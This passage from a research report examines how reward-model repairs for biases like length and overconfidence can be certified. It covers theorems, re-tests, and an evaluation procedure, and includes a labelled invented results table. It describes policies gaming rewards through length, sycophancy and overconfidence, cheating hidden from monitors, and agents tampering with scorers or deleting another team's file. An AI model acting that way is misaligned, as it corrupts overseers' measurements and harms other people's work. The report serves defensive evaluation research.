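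Adding a layer doesn't always cost more. In Gomez's study, the written ban alone raised the cost per attempt by 14%, but the ban and reporting tool together cost about the same as using neither, with no measurable loss in problems solved. The ban may have made agents deliberate over a conflict that the tool let them resolve.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the fine-tuning data when developers can verify it, and otherwise using a penalty during training. Filtering requires a reliable check of each example, but developers do it only once, and it adds nothing to the reward that a policy could learn to game.

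## How can anyone tell that a combined defence has worked?

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled responses. The repair appears to have worked if the model still ranks these responses accurately and its scores no longer rise with length. But a policy trained on the repaired reward will produce responses unlike those in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues call the benchmark responses the audit distribution and the policy's responses the policy-induced distribution, and they prove a theorem about what developers can learn from each.

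### What a fixed test set can't reveal

According to the first theorem, no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate a successful repair from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the audit set. This covers ranking accuracy, correlations between reward and length, and any combination of such scores, so the theorem applies to RewardBench and RM-Bench.

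Let $r$ be the original reward, $r'$ the repaired one, $R$ the true reward, and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ features such as length and confidence. Let $B$ be any score that depends only on the joint distribution of $(r, r', R, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$ in the audit data. For any $\beta > 0$, Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Every such $B$ has the same value in all four cases, but the policy trained on $r'$ is a success in one, a contaminated success in another, a substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth.

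The proof uses Gaussian features, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose a repair removes a weight of $a$ on length, and the true reward is $w$ times quality. The repair then changes the trained policy's average confidence and average true reward by

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}), \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{a w}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length}, \text{quality})$$

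Both covariances describe the reference model's responses. Neither formula includes the covariances of the audit responses, so with the same audit data, each change can have any sign depending on the reference model.

Removing several shortcuts at once has the same problem, because each removed weight adds another term of the same form. The outcome then depends on more covariances that can't be seen in the audit data.

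Rechecking the targeted shortcut doesn't show that a combined defence has worked either. If a developer estimates a length bias from the audit data and subtracts it, the bias in those data becomes zero by construction, whatever the trained policy does.

The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the reference model, which is true of standard benchmarks. If they did, a developer who knew the responses' true rewards could in principle weight each response by $e^{r'/\beta}$ and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. Under strong optimisation this would require a very large sample, because a few rare, high-scoring responses would carry nearly all the weight.

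Reward models that score better on benchmarks have sometimes trained worse policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. In the creative-writing experiment described earlier, the scorer that predicted human preferences less accurately trained the better policy.

Benchmarks that check only rankings also miss changes in the size of the scores. In the earlier example with two shortcuts, removing the length weight lowers the standard deviation of the reward from 0.53 to 0.40, which also weakens optimisation. If the developer scales the repaired reward back up to its old spread, average confidence shifts by 0.53 instead of 0.40. A repair can therefore look safer than it is because the policy has had less pressure to exploit any shortcut.

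### What the trained policies can reveal

The second theorem concerns a direct comparison. Train one policy, $\pi$, on the original reward and another, $\pi'$, on the repaired reward, starting from the same reference model. Then measure

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

for every shortcut $j$ that the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the sign of $\Delta J$, together with whether any $\Delta_j$ differs from zero, always gives the right category from their classification. The result also covers methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

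This is nearly true by definition, because the categories are defined by these same quantities, but it is useful for showing developers what to measure. AlpacaEval, for example, tests a policy's own responses and estimates the true reward. But its results don't show what happened to confidence or sycophancy, so developers can't use it to distinguish a success from a contaminated success.

Measured changes are almost never exactly zero, so developers have to decide in advance how large a change they will tolerate. Suppose two policies each answer 1,000 questions, about 56% of them correctly. If their errors are independent, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 percentage points. A small experiment can therefore make every repair seem free of side effects, because it can't detect changes in how much the policy relies on each shortcut. To claim that reliance on a shortcut hasn't meaningfully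 changed, a developer should show that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within the tolerance, not just that it includes zero.

Changes can also cancel out in an average. If a repair makes half the responses more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount, $\Delta_j$ is zero. Developers can catch this by comparing each feature's full distribution as well as its mean.

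### Two published fixes, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues applied this reasoning when they re-tested two fixes for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. The fixes were Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction.

Calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, reducing it from 0.316 to 0.037, but the results were much worse among responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, all four recent reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and three of them had correlations further from zero than before calibration. On GSM8K, all five models ended up favouring longer responses, and the four recent ones had higher correlations than before.

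A pooled correlation can mislead. Suppose a reward model scores answers of 90 and 110 words to an easy question, and answers of 290 and 310 words to a hard one. In each pair, it gives the shorter answer 2 points and the longer one 1 point. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is only −0.1, even though the shorter answer scores higher in both pairs. To avoid this, Lamparth and colleagues recommend estimating a bias from differences between responses to the same prompt.

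Calibration also lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selected GSM8K answers by 3.6 points, and each fix worsened the AlpacaEval responses that at least one reward model selected. But the re-test doesn't meet the researchers' own standard, because they did not track the other shortcuts in the selected responses.

They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success:

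- Five had at least one setting in which the true reward fell. For two of these, the evidence came from the re-test.
- Twelve reported that the true reward rose in the policy's own responses, but did not track the other shortcuts as the theorem requires.
- Thirteen did not measure the change in true reward in the policy's responses at all.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, even though a length fix is likely to affect it. The survey doesn't show that the methods failed. The twelve in the second group may well include real successes, but their published results are equally consistent with a contaminated success.

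### A test for a combined defence

Lamparth and colleagues turn the theorems into advice for anyone who claims to have fixed a bias. For a combined defence, it leads to the following procedure:

1. Before training, choose a measure of true reward, a list of shortcuts and a tolerance for each. Don't measure success with a scorer that also supplied the reward.
2. Choose at least two reference models from different families.
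3. From each one, optimise a policy against the original reward and another against the repaired reward, with the same prompts and settings. Repeat with several random seeds.
4. Compare the true reward and every shortcut on the list.
5. Report the spread of the rewards before and after the repair. If it changed, repeat the test with the repaired reward scaled to the old spread.
6. Remove one layer at a time and test again.

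The last step goes beyond their advice, but a combined defence needs it because the overall result could be good even if one layer does nothing, or does harm that the others make up for.

Best-of-N takes the least compute for the third step, but it can only select responses that the reference model already writes. A short GRPO run can make rare behaviour common, though it may still end too soon. In the rubric experiments described earlier, the policy did not exploit self-praise until after step 450. An exposure audit can help determine how long the run should be.

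Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The experiments on formatting, translation and research agents give good reasons to track three more properties.

| Shortcut | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| Length | Tokens per response to the same prompts |
| Confidence | Stated probability of being right, minus actual accuracy |
| Sycophancy | How often the policy abandons a correct answer when challenged |
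| Format | How often it uses lists, headers or bold text that the task doesn't need |
| Language | How often it uses the wrong language, according to a detector that played no part in training |
| Evidence use | How often its answer fails to change when a relevant fact in its sources changes |

### Reading the results

The next table shows invented results for a developer who tests three layers: a length penalty, a correction for overconfidence, and a check that sources support the answer. A, B and C are reference models from different families. Each figure is the change from a policy trained on the original reward, in percentage points except for length. The tolerance is 2 points. Every confidence interval is narrow enough to support the classifications, and format and language stayed within their tolerances.

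| Layers and model | True reward | Length | Overconfidence | Sycophancy | Ignored evidence | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length penalty, A | −6 | −20% | +7 | 0 | +1 | Harmful substitution |
| Penalty and confidence correction, A | +4 | −18% | −3 | +1 | +9 | Contaminated success |
| All three, A | +5 | −17% | −4 | 0 | −8 | Success |
| All three, B | −5 | −31% | −3 | +1 | −6 | Overcorrection |
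| All three, C | +1 | −16% | −3 | −1 | −7 | No effect |

The first row resembles the GRPO experiment, in which a length penalty made a policy less accurate and more overconfident. The second layer corrects the overconfidence and raises the true reward, but the policy now ignores its sources more often. A developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy would have concluded that the combined defence worked.

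With all three layers, model A improves and no untargeted shortcut changes. Model B gets worse with the same repaired reward, perhaps because its longer answers contained useful detail. The developer should therefore try a weaker length penalty. Any benchmark of the reward model would give the same score in both cases, as the first theorem implies. Averaging the last three rows would also hide the difference, because the mean change in true reward is close to zero.

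The "no effect" result for model C is ambiguous. The policy ignores evidence less often, but the true reward hardly changes. Either better use of evidence made no difference to these tasks, or the measure of true reward doesn't reflect it. If the measure is at fault, the developer should improve it before judging the defence.

### Lower cheating rates in new models

A developer can train the same model with and without a defence, but outsiders usually see only the finished model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In reports dated November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for an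 earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These are large differences, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But the tracker lists results by model and doesn't identify the defences used. A developer may change the training data, rewards, monitors and instructions between models, and any of these changes could reduce cheating. According to CyberScoop, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and they suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible, which still leaves most of the defences as possible causes.

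A low rate could also mean that penalties have pushed cheating into forms that a monitor misses, as in the toy task by Hu and colleagues. An outside test may miss them too. The benchmark is only indirect evidence about learned reward models, because Faisal describes cases such as tampering with a scorer or deleting a file that another team was using, which are very different from padding an answer.

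### What no test can certify

The second theorem assumes that developers have listed every shortcut that matters, and they can never be sure of that. Before OpenAI's Nerdy personality, for instance, nobody would have listed creature words. Developers can extend their lists by asking people to compare responses from the two policies without telling them what to look for. A program can also search for wording that distinguishes one policy's responses from the other's, but neither method can show that the list is complete.

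Another way to test a defence is to plant a known shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to coding and terminal tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Human inspection and LLM judges are less reliable. Efroni also tests whether a prompt can prevent exploits that it doesn't anticipate. Developers of reward models could similarly add a bias, such as a bonus for a favoured word, without telling the people who design the defence. If the policy still learns to exploit the bias, the defence has failed. If it doesn't, the defence may still miss a natural bias that is harder to recognise.

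Judging whether a defence has worked requires a trusted measure of true reward, even with a complete list of shortcuts. For some tasks, even experts can't supply one. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate the same responses about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to interviews, the disagreements came from incompatible clinical frameworks, so more ratings would not settle which responses were better. A developer could report the change in true reward separately under each framework. If a repair raises it under one and lowers it under another, whether the defence worked depends on which framework the developer accepts.
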